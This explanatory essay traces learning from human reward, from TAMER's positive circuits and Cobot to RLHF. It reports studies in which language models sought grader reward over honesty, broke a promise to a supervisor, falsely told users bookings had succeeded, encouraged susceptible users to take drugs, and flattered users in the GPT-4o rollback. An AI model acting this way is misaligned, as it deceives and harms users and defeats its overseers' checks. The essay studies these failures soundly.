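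The trainers were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They had to teach "Kermitbot", a robot frog, to find water as fast as possible. They first steered the robot to the water three times and practised training it. Then each trained an agent with one of five discount factors, which Knox and Stone had assigned at random. The session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

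| γ | Trainers | Robots that reached the water five times | Compared with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | p = 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | p = 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 1 to 3 | No test reported |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | p = 0.0006 |

Knox and Stone published the success rates as a chart. The counts in the table follow from their group sizes and p-values, and the range for γ = 0.99 follows from their remark that success fell steadily as γ rose. The groups are small, so the result at γ = 0.9 is weak and wouldn't be significant after correcting for three comparisons. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is much harder to attribute to chance.

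The trainers adapted to their robot's discount factor. All ten who had a myopic robot gave more praise than blame, while most of those with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more blame than praise. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." At every discount factor, the trainers whose robots never reached the water had a higher ratio of praise to blame than all the others. As γ rose, robots began to fail at lower ratios. Positive circuits explain why a higher proportion of praise went with failure.

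Adapting did not solve the problem for most trainers. After training, Knox and Stone searched each trainer's reward model for loops and found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 models (83 per cent). (Their 2014 article also gives 86.6 per cent in a preview of its results, and *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) gives 66.7 per cent, which in the original study was the share of trainers who praised more than they punished.) Even among trainers who mostly punished, half left a positive circuit.

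The seven trainers without a positive circuit all had far-sighted or moderately far-sighted robots. All ten trainers in the myopic group had therefore created one, yet they all taught the task perfectly. The same feedback would have taught a far-sighted agent very badly, so it would be misleading to call a positive circuit a mistake by the trainer.

### Short horizons in the earlier projects

When a formula supplies the reward, designers rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone checked the earlier projects that used human reward, writing to the researchers where necessary, and found that all of them discounted future reward more heavily than usual. These projects included those in the earlier chronology and a robot that Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues trained by voice in 2010.

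| Project | Task | γ | Delay that halves a reward's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Both kinds | 0 | Later rewards don't count |
| Cobot | Continuing | 0.7 | 2 actions |
| Sophie's Kitchen | Episodic | 0.75 | 2.4 actions |
| Suay and Chernova | Continuing | 0.75 | 2.4 actions |
| Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues | Episodic | 0.9 | 6.6 actions |
| León and colleagues | Continuing | 0.9 | 6.6 actions |
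| Pilarski and colleagues | Continuing | 0.99 | 69 steps, or a third of a second |

The last project also gave little weight to later rewards, despite its discount factor of 0.99, because its steps were so short. Pilarski and colleagues were training the controller of an artificial limb, which took a step every 5 milliseconds. A reward one second away was 200 steps off, so it counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent of its full value.

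Nobody had pointed out this pattern before. The designers may have tried higher discount factors and seen them fail, or they may just have wanted agents that responded quickly. Either way, the low values would have protected the agents from many positive circuits, so the success of these projects is weak evidence that human reward can safely replace a programmed reward at the usual settings.

However, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) concede in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that the trainer of a myopic agent has to micromanage it, telling it square by square which way to go.

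### Making the goal a way back to the start

Positive circuits do so much damage because reaching the goal ends the praise. Knox and Stone therefore repeated the grid experiment as a continuing task. In both versions the robot went back to the start after finding the water, but in the continuing version the program treated the water as leading to the starting square and counted the praise it could earn on its next trip.

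In the example above, a robot that kept repeating the 19-move path would now earn +1 per move indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, that is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, twice as much as the loop.

The change also makes a trainer's general level of generosity irrelevant. If she adds the same amount c to every reward in a task that never ends, the value of every policy rises by c + γc + γ²c + …, or c / (1 − γ), so the best policy doesn't change. In an episodic task, the extra praise stops at the goal, so policies that take longer to get there gain more from it. A continuing task can't fix praise for the wrong behaviour. A loop that earned 1.5 per move would be worth 150 at γ = 0.99, and the robot would still choose it over the water.

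This time Knox and Stone had between 20 and 23 trainers in each group. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 moves, the highest success rate of any group. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 did, and 12 of 23 did at γ = 1, which makes little sense for a task without an end. The difference between 0.99 and 1 narrowly missed statistical significance, and no other pair of groups differed significantly. Generous trainers no longer did worse, and for γ up to 0.9, those who gave a higher proportion of praise had more successful robots, as you would expect if praise mostly follows good behaviour.

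A later experiment randomly assigned new trainers to the continuing or episodic version. Knox and Stone added a black pit that was closer to the start than the water and also sent the robot back. All the robots had γ = 0.99. With VI-TAMER, robots in the continuing version were far more likely to reach the water ten times than those in the episodic version (p < 0.0001). This is firmer evidence than a comparison of two studies run at different times, although the groups had only 15 and 16 trainers.

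Knox and Stone rejected the easy remedy of turning all human reward into negative numbers. Punishing every move can work in an episodic task that ends only at the goal, because the robot will hurry there to make the punishment stop. If the task can also end in failure, such as falling into a pit, punishing every move teaches the robot to jump into the nearest pit. A designer who made all reward negative would be assuming that every ending is good, and the trainer could no longer indicate which endings she wants.

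### Knowing where the water is

In the continuing task, short-sighted robots with γ up to 0.9 did about as well as a far-sighted one with γ = 0.99, so this result alone gives little reason to prefer far-sighted agents. Knox and Stone then gave the robots that had learned the task two more tests, to see whether they had learned anything besides the route.

In one test, each robot started from each of ten squares that were not on the best route, some of which it might never have visited. Of the 19 successful robots trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten squares. Robots trained with lower discount factors did so less often. Some of this difference may come from experience, because robots with different discount factors may have visited different parts of the grid during training.

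The other test blocked the square two below the water, so the usual route no longer worked. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 found another way. Only one of 14 did at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none below 0.9.

A myopic robot learns which move its trainer would praise on each square, but not what the route is for, so it has nothing to guide it when the praised move is blocked. A far-sighted robot can learn from the same key presses that the region around the water is valuable, and can then plan a new way there. Knox and Stone were hopeful that such an agent might one day find a far better policy than its trainer had in mind, although ten of the 19 best robots still failed to get round one blocked square.

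An agent that maximises approval may fail at the task partly because trainers put little information about the goal into their rewards. If a trainer gives +1 for each move along her preferred route and −1 for every other move, her rewards contain information only about the route, however far ahead the agent looks. Trainers' own descriptions of what they did fit this strategy. If the goal is for a robot to reach water, a reward of +1 at the water and 0 elsewhere would contain information only about the goal, but the robot would have to find the water once before it learned anything.

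### When the agent can't plan for every square

VI-TAMER can recalculate every value 40 times per move because the grid is tiny. In a large task, a program has to focus on the situations it is likely to reach soon. Knox and Stone built a second version, aVI-TAMER, that planned possible routes of up to 40 moves from the robot's position, using a search method that had worked well in the game of Go. This version updated nearby squares often and distant ones rarely or never.

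In the continuing task at γ = 0.99, robots took a median of 70 moves to find the water for the first time using VI-TAMER and 250 using aVI-TAMER. The shortest route was 19 moves.

Knox and Stone suspected that generous praise was again the cause. Every square starts with a value of 0. When the trainer praises the robot near the start, the squares there acquire positive values, while squares that the program hasn't updated stay at 0. The robot therefore goes back to where it has been praised. It never gets near the water, so the trainer can't praise it for moves there and nothing corrects the values. In several of the trained robots they examined, the program had never updated the distant squares.

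aVI-TAMER also made fewer updates, a median of 589 per move against VI-TAMER's 4,800. Knox and Stone doubted that this mattered much, since four times as many updates would have let the program search less than one move deeper in every direction. They didn't run a faster version to check.

Starting unexplored squares with high values would make the robot explore thoroughly, but often against the trainer's explicit feedback, and she would conclude that it wasn't listening. Knox and Stone suggested a milder version that starts unexplored moves with roughly the average reward, but they didn't test it.

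Treating the task as continuing gave aVI-TAMER no clear overall advantage, though it may have made good behaviour more stable. Of the robots that found the shortest route early on, 4 of 11 later relapsed in the continuing task, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic one, but this difference could be due to chance. When Knox and Stone reran the 19 Mountain Car models as a continuing task, the car did better than before at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, but it still did especially badly above 0.9.

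In the episodic version of the pit experiment, more robots reached the water ten times with aVI-TAMER than with VI-TAMER (p = 0.04), even though VI-TAMER was the better planner. Its better planning presumably helped it find positive circuits and stay in them. When the learning objective is wrong, a less capable planner may therefore be more useful.

Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for applications. For research, they favoured far-sighted agents in continuing tasks, where they expected the largest gains. Knox and colleagues also judged that TAMER was still better at many complex tasks than any far-sighted method of learning from human reward.

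### Reward-seeking in language models

Knox and Stone knew their agents' learning objectives because they had written them. Developers of current language models also use reinforcement learning, but they write a *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's output, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The resulting model might do what its developers intended, or it might do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. Its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

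*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a July report from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls the second possibility *reward-seeking*. In one example, a user asked a partly trained model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Single examples like this are suggestive, but a model may also recognise an obvious hint about grading as a test. The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader, by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one set of documents, the grader favours one way of writing a list in the Python programming language, called a comprehension, while users prefer another, called a for-loop. A second copy of the model learns the reverse. Neither style is more correct.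 The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader favours them and users don't) − (share when users favour them and the grader doesn't).

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap. The documents have to make the grader's taste conflict with the users' because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users shared it and write comprehensions to please them.

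*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions, whether the grader's preference conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. The growth was clear on two of the four main coding tests and patchy on the other two.

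Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its coding task without that tool.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

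The late version was already breaking the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about a ruthless grader didn't corrupt it. The 9 per cent figure is more informative because it shows that the late version could keep its word, and mostly did when the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

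To check the method, the researchers also measured models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one model, the average gap on comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 without that training. For a second model, whose tendency to cheat was weaker, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The method therefore detected a difference that other people had created for their own purposes, which is better support than a test on the researchers' own models.

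The o3 result comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the model in ways that nobody measured. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The grader scores the model's work rather than rewarding each step, so the model can't accumulate reward by repeating a positive circuit. But the gap between the learning objective and the task objective has become harder to see. A trainer who watched Kermitbot walk in circles knew at once that something had gone wrong, and Knox and Stone could fix it by changing γ or by making the goal lead onward instead of ending the task. A competent reward-seeker, by contrast, gets good marks, even on tests of its honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that if developers catch such a model misbehaving and train it to stop,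 it may learn only that this grader checks for this misbehaviour.

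## Did trainers manipulate the agents, or agents their trainers?

A person's praise changes how an agent behaves, which in turn changes how the person praises it. Someone who shares an agent with other people could exploit this by rewarding it for things the others dislike. A designer could build an agent that prompts its trainer to give extra feedback. An agent could also learn that influencing people brings reward, even if its designer didn't intend this.

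Cobot was the early agent most open to abuse by its trainers, but the fullest account of it mentions nobody who rewarded it strategically or out of malice. Some early agents influenced their trainers through behaviour that researchers had programmed, whereas language models have learned to flatter and deceive simulated users because doing so earned better ratings.

### Many trainers, one agent

Sophie and the TAMER agents each had one trainer, so trainers could not work against each other, but Cobot had hundreds. Isbell and colleagues expected a few enthusiasts to dominate Cobot's training, and gave each user a separate learner partly for that reason. Shelton predicted that people who knew they were training a system would "employ all kinds of reward strategies" to steer it. Shelton cited the Cobot experiment for this, but the long 2006 article on Cobot describes no user who did so.

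The article does document misuse of Cobot's other functions. Isbell and colleagues thought it was debatable whether Cobot or its users were to blame for the spam. The remedies were the "silence" verb and the regulars' power to have Cobot ignore someone. Both affected other people's experience of Cobot more directly than a reward did.

Some trainers seem to have pushed harder than others. If a user rewarded the same action several times, Cobot added the rewards together. User M gave about 608 units of reward and punishment for 594 actions, or roughly one unit each. User S gave about 106 units for 69 actions, or 1.5 each, so S must often have rewarded or punished an action more than once. S may have felt strongly about those actions or may have wanted more influence. Under Shelton's voting scheme, a person gains nothing by exaggerating every reward and punishment to the same degree.

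The lack of recorded cases doesn't show that nobody tried. A user who punished roll calls to spite M would have left the same record as one who found them dull. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to ask users for their reasons or check whether anyone's feedback changed when a particular rival entered the room.

### Playing badly for attention

Cobot's users gave less feedback as time went on, and a designer might want an agent that wins their attention back. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues tried this with a TAMER agent that played Tetris worse whenever its trainer went quiet. They compared it to the idea that children misbehave to get attention.

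The program kept a running measure of how often the trainer responded, which gave most weight to the last few moves. After each move it updated two numbers:

a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer responded, or 0.2a if not

b ← 0.2b + 1

The measure was a / b, and it made the agent react to a lapse almost at once. It equals 1 for a trainer who has responded to every move so far. If she skips a move after a long run of responses, it falls to 0.2, and a second skipped move lowers it to 0.04. If she skips only one move and then responds, it rises to 0.84.

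The agent ranked the possible placements by predicted reward, then picked at random from five of them: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down the ranking, the middle one and the worst. The lower the measure, the more likely it was to pick a low-ranked one.

The researchers divided 79 students into three groups. Nineteen trained an ordinary agent that always made the move it rated best, and 30 trained the agent that reacted to their silences. The other 30 trained an agent that played badly according to the feedback record of someone in the second group. The researchers included this third group to separate the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play that follows the trainer's own silence.

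Across all 79 students, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. To test learning, the researchers froze what each agent had learned so far at regular intervals and had it play 20 games, always making its best move. The ordinary agents cleared significantly more lines than both the agents that reacted to silence (p = 0.015) and those that followed someone else's record (p = 0.024).

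Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had consistently cleared more than ten lines a game, reasoning that deliberate bad play is hard to notice in an agent that already plays badly. Among these trainers, those whose agents reacted to silence gave the most feedback, but the difference from the ordinary group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The researchers concluded from this that misbehaviour can increase feedback, and even that they had established the first causal link between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention.

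That conclusion is too strong. The selection kept 16 of the 19 people with ordinary agents but only ten of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because dropping one person meant dropping their match too. An agent that plays badly on purpose is probably harder to train, so the people who succeeded with one may have been unusually diligent from the start. They might have given an ordinary agent just as much feedback.

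Knox and colleagues offered two plausible explanations for the poorer learning. Feedback on bad moves may teach an agent to tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, when it needs to tell the best from the second best. Or the trainers may have become frustrated and judged less carefully. The researchers suggested distinguishing between these explanations by relabelling all the recorded moves with one fixed set of judgements, but they did not report doing so.

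### Does it matter if people know they are teaching?

In the same paper, Knox and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn more if its trainers didn't know they were training it. Some of the researchers suspected that people who knew they were teaching would stop giving feedback once the agent seemed good enough. If so, a designer might get better results by misleading them. Others expected teachers to pay closer attention than people who thought they were only criticising the agent.

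The researchers told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback, and told another 30 that they were criticising a recording, although the agent was learning from them too. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. For both measures, the researchers calculated that no difference was more than four times as probable as a difference, under a standard assumption about how large a difference might be. This is better evidence of no difference than a non-significant result, which can just mean that a study was too small.

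The wording of the instructions may have mattered more. In this experiment, the researchers asked people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, and people responded very often. In the misbehaviour experiment, they asked people to press a key only if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent, and even people training an ordinary agent responded less often. These were two separate experiments, but a designer who wants more feedback could try asking for it in the instructions before building an agent that misbehaves to get it.

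### The bar on the screen

An agent can also influence its trainer through what the screen shows about it. Li, Hung and colleagues proposed two such displays for TAMER in 2013. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, by Li, Whiteson and colleagues, analysed them more fully in 2015. People recruited over the internet trained a Tetris agent for as long as they liked within a week, and the analysis covered 51 of them. One group saw only the game. A second group also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game so far. A third saw bars showing how uncertain the agent was about each move.

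The uncertainty bar measured how far the present board was from boards on which the trainer had already commented:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the three most similar boards that had received feedback. If these are 2, 4 and 10, the uncertainty is 3.8. If the trainer then presses either key, the current board joins the list at a distance of 0. The three nearest distances become 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty drops to 1.2, whether her judgement was right or wrong.

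| | Game only | Past scores shown | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | – | 2.2 times more (p < 0.02) | 1.3 times more (p = 0.05) |
| Moves during training | – | 5.7 times more (p < 0.01) | 2.7 times more (p = 0.076) |
| Key presses | – | 1.7 times more (p = 0.03) | 3.9 times more (p < 0.02) |
| Lines per game after training | 927 | 1,242 (p = 0.27) | 645 (p = 0.24) |

Both displays led people to train for longer and give more feedback. They also seem to have changed what people were trying to do. Compared with the control group, trainers who saw past scores pressed a key less often per move, while those who saw the uncertainty bar pressed one more often.

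The effect on learning is less certain. Li and colleagues report that agents played better when trainers saw past scores and worse when trainers saw the uncertainty bar, but neither difference is statistically significant. If the differences are real, they fit the saying the researchers quote, "you get what you measure". Trainers who saw a score tried to raise it, and trainers who saw uncertainty tried to reduce it, which they could do by pressing keys at random.

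Li and colleagues checked whether random key presses could explain the poor scores. In the control group's records, they added random praise or blame to some of the moves that had received no feedback. When they added it to a quarter of those moves, the resulting agents had about the same final score and average uncertainty as those in the uncertainty group. But the researchers had tried several proportions, and this one fitted less well after the first 400 moves. The simulation shows that distraction could produce such a result, though other habits might too.

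Among trainers who saw the uncertainty bar and filled in a questionnaire, the more empathetic ones trained worse agents (r = −0.73). Perhaps they felt they should respond whenever the agent seemed unsure. The researchers tested 24 correlations, so this one could easily be a coincidence.

None of these agents had learned to influence anybody. Knox and colleagues wrote the rule that made their agent misbehave, and Li and colleagues decided what the bars would show. The learning algorithm in Li's experiment had no access to the numbers in the bars. If a display led trainers to give worse feedback, the agent could not detect this or change the display.

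### Chatbots that learn what pleases people

A chatbot's user reads its reply before rating it, so the reply can influence the rating by changing the user's mind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and other language models supplied the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like those rated well and fewer like those rated badly, and started the next round with the updated model.

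In one setting, the simulated user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Without being told to, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them because they gave good ratings to replies that did. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

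Most real people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. Suppose two users in every 100 want encouragement and the rest want sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 good ratings, one that encourages everyone gets two, and one that can tell the users apart and gives each what they want gets 100.

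This selective behaviour is hard to detect because the model treats nearly everyone well. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the filter caught lies about successful bookings, so the model learned the subtler tactic of steering users away from booking.

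The main weakness of the study is that all the users were simulated. The researchers instructed them to reward the wrong things, and described the susceptible ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target these users when the researchers did not describe them as gullible. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a few real users give ratings like these, which seems likely. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback misled real evaluators about factual and coding questions. The simulations show that a model can learn to find and exploit such people, but not how often this would happen in a real product.

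### The GPT-4o update

According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update four days later because it flattered users and endorsed harmful and delusional statements. In OpenAI's description, which lennxa reposted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

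User ratings influenced the update at two stages. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says the company added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before a launch, OpenAI also let a small number of users try the new model and looked at their ratings, among other measures. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", but good results from the user trial persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. Such a trial is poorly suited to catching flattery, because users who enjoy flattery will rate the model highly.

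It is harder to say how much the ratings contributed to the behaviour. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying it believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* blames the ratings more than OpenAI did. The episode is good evidence that a company can release a model that pleases people too much, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings alone will produce one.

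In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret taking a chatbot's advice. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and Knox and Stone's far-sighted robots found more ways to collect approval than their myopic ones. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. They saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour when they tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable for this to be reassuring.

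The o3 models that Højmark and colleagues studied in 2026 also came to side more with whoever graded them. This tendency is related, but the graders in o3's training were automated, so the experiment doesn't show a model learning to manipulate a person.

### What the early agents lacked

Some early agents took advantage of their trainers. A dog that paces up and down a path for praise is exploiting a positive circuit, but it only collects praise its trainer was already willing to give and does nothing to change her mind.

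TAMER's Tetris agent could not have learned to manipulate its trainer. It could only place pieces, and its reward model predicted praise from changes to the board, with no input for whether the trainer was bored, flattered or looking away. Even if bad play did regain a distracted trainer's attention, the agent had no way to represent this.

A TAMER agent also had no incentive to influence its trainer's future feedback. Suppose a bad move draws a punishment of −1 but regains the trainer's attention, so that each of the next three moves earns +1 in praise it would otherwise have missed. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bad move is worth −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 1.4, so an agent that could predict all this would make it. With TAMER's discount factor of 0, which ignores future rewards, the move is worth −1.

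Being myopic keeps a Tetris agent from manipulating its trainer, but it doesn't stop a chatbot. In Williams's drug example, the model wrote one reply and received one rating, so it could win approval and do harm without planning ahead.

The language model also learned from far more material than the earlier agents. Williams and colleagues prepared about 77,000 opening situations for the conversations about temptations alone, whereas Cobot received feedback on 3,171 actions in five months. The Tetris agent started with all its weights at zero, but Llama had already learned from human writing how people comfort, flatter and lie to one another. Training on ratings only had to make some of this behavior more likely.

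Cobot came closest to having the means to manipulate people. It talked to its trainers, knew which of them were present and learned a separate policy for each, as a chatbot would have to do to single out susceptible users. But it learned only which of nine kinds of action to take, and fixed procedures supplied the words. It could learn that M liked roll calls, but not how to word one to flatter M. Its stock comments on the room included "Everyone here is friendly", but its statistics on recent activity determined whether it said so.

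## What did RLHF keep and what did it change?

A TAMER agent learns nothing while its trainer is silent. That was tolerable for Tetris, but a program that learns an Atari game from the pixels on the screen may need thousands of hours of play, and nobody will give feedback throughout. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reduced the amount of feedback needed. Like Knox and Stone, they fitted a reward model to people's judgements, but they then let the agent practise on its own with rewards from the model and asked people for more judgements only occasionally. They also replaced the "good" and "bad" keys with a choice between two short video clips.

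### Choosing between two clips

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes a system that runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that a reward model predicts. The second picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from recordings of the agent and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The third keeps refitting the reward model to all the choices so far.

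Write R₁ for the sum of the predicted rewards in the first clip and R₂ for the sum in the second. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

The formula resembles chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings determines each one's chance of winning. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer the first option. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the chance to 71 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

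Even a trainer who would press "good" for nearly everything can't prefer both clips in a comparison. If the model added one point to the reward for every step, the totals for both clips would rise by the same amount, and the predicted probability of preferring either clip wouldn't change. Comparisons therefore cancel out a trainer's general generosity, but they also can't show whether an average step deserves praise or blame. The researchers shifted the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero.

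"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. On simulated robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to scores, even when a simulated judge gave perfectly accurate scores. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

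### Backflips and endless rallies

With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons per game, they improved substantially on most of seven Atari games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro the agent did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the true reward, because people preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking, which earns no points in the game.

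People took three to five seconds per comparison, and each task needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. They judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, so reducing the feedback further would not have saved much.

The team also trained behaviours for which nobody had a reward formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves, and each result with human feedback comes from a single run. The experiments therefore show that the method can work, but not how reliably it works when a newcomer gives the feedback.

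The agents still needed people to keep judging their behaviour during training. In one test, all the comparisons came from a simulated judge at the start of training. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and endlessly repeated the same rally. Knox and Stone's Mountain Car agents had failed in a similar way when trained on fixed reward models. A reward model is accurate only for behaviour similar to what people have judged, and the agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

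### From clips to chatbots

Researchers began to apply RLHF to language models in 2019, and OpenAI credited the method when it announced ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic procedure. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between replies and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to write replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

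| | Cobot | TAMER | Christiano and colleagues | Usual RLHF for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Users of a chat room | Someone who has come to train the agent | Mostly paid contractors | Paid annotators |
| What they judge | Live behaviour | Live behaviour | Recorded clips, throughout training | Written replies, usually in batches |
| Form of feedback | Reward or punishment | Reward or punishment | Comparison | Comparison |
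| What the agent learns from | Raw signals | Reward model | Reward model | Reward model |
| How far ahead it looks | A few actions (γ = 0.7) | Next reward only | Many steps | One reply |
| Number of trainers | 254, with a separate learner for each | One | Several, pooled | Many, pooled |

The reward model is the main thing RLHF has in common with TAMER, but RLHF gave up the quick exchange between trainer and agent. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) criticises the 2017 method for the long lag between a person's feedback and the agent's learning. A TAMER trainer sees the effect of a key press within a move or two and can change her approach. A contractor comparing clips for the 2017 method may see the agent improve in later clips, but can't tell which of her choices made the difference.

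RLHF also dropped Cobot's use of separate learners for people with different tastes. A reward model trained on pooled judgments gives a reply the same score no matter who will read it, so when annotators disagree, it can only represent a compromise between them.

### Influence or resemblance?

Christiano and colleagues cite three works on TAMER. They acknowledge that it also learned a reward function, but say it did so in much simpler settings, where an agent could learn the desired policy fairly quickly. They also cite COACH and Pilarski's work on an artificial limb, but object that those agents learned only while a trainer was giving feedback. They cite nothing on Cobot, Sophie's Kitchen or the virtual dogs.

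"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) credits its basic approach to a different line of work, the 2012 and 2014 papers in which Riad Akrour and colleagues fitted a reward function to people's preferences between whole runs of an agent. Its use of short clips closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, who had tested the idea only with simulated feedback.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar history. It traces modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011, and treats Cobot and TAMER as earlier methods that learned directly from human reward. This understates TAMER's similarity to RLHF, since TAMER also put a learned model between the person and the policy. Lambert starts his history with TAMER, which he describes as one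 of the first papers with an approach "similar to modern RLHF". An earlier history, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), goes back to Bentham's utilitarianism and a logic book of 1662, but its examples of early RLHF date from 2017.

The record supports calling TAMER a known predecessor of RLHF, but the 2017 paper names other work as its model. Cobot's influence was indirect at most. Its clearest connection to TAMER is Peter Stone, one of the five authors of Isbell and colleagues' 2001 Cobot paper, who published TAMER with Knox seven years later.

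The 2017 team removed the endings from their tasks, so that each Atari game became one continuous episode. The end of a game signals to an agent that something has gone wrong, and the team wanted it to learn about the task only from people. Knox and Stone had recommended the same change for far-sighted agents, but for a different reason. The team appear to have borrowed the idea, since they cite Knox and Stone's 2013 article on such agents.

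### Is the reward model predicting reward?

The formula for preferences assumes that people choose the clip with more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) doubt this in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches water. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the water, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time, but nearly everyone would presumably choose the first.

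Knox's group propose that people judge how far each step falls short of the best one available. Their measure is the *optimal advantage*,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

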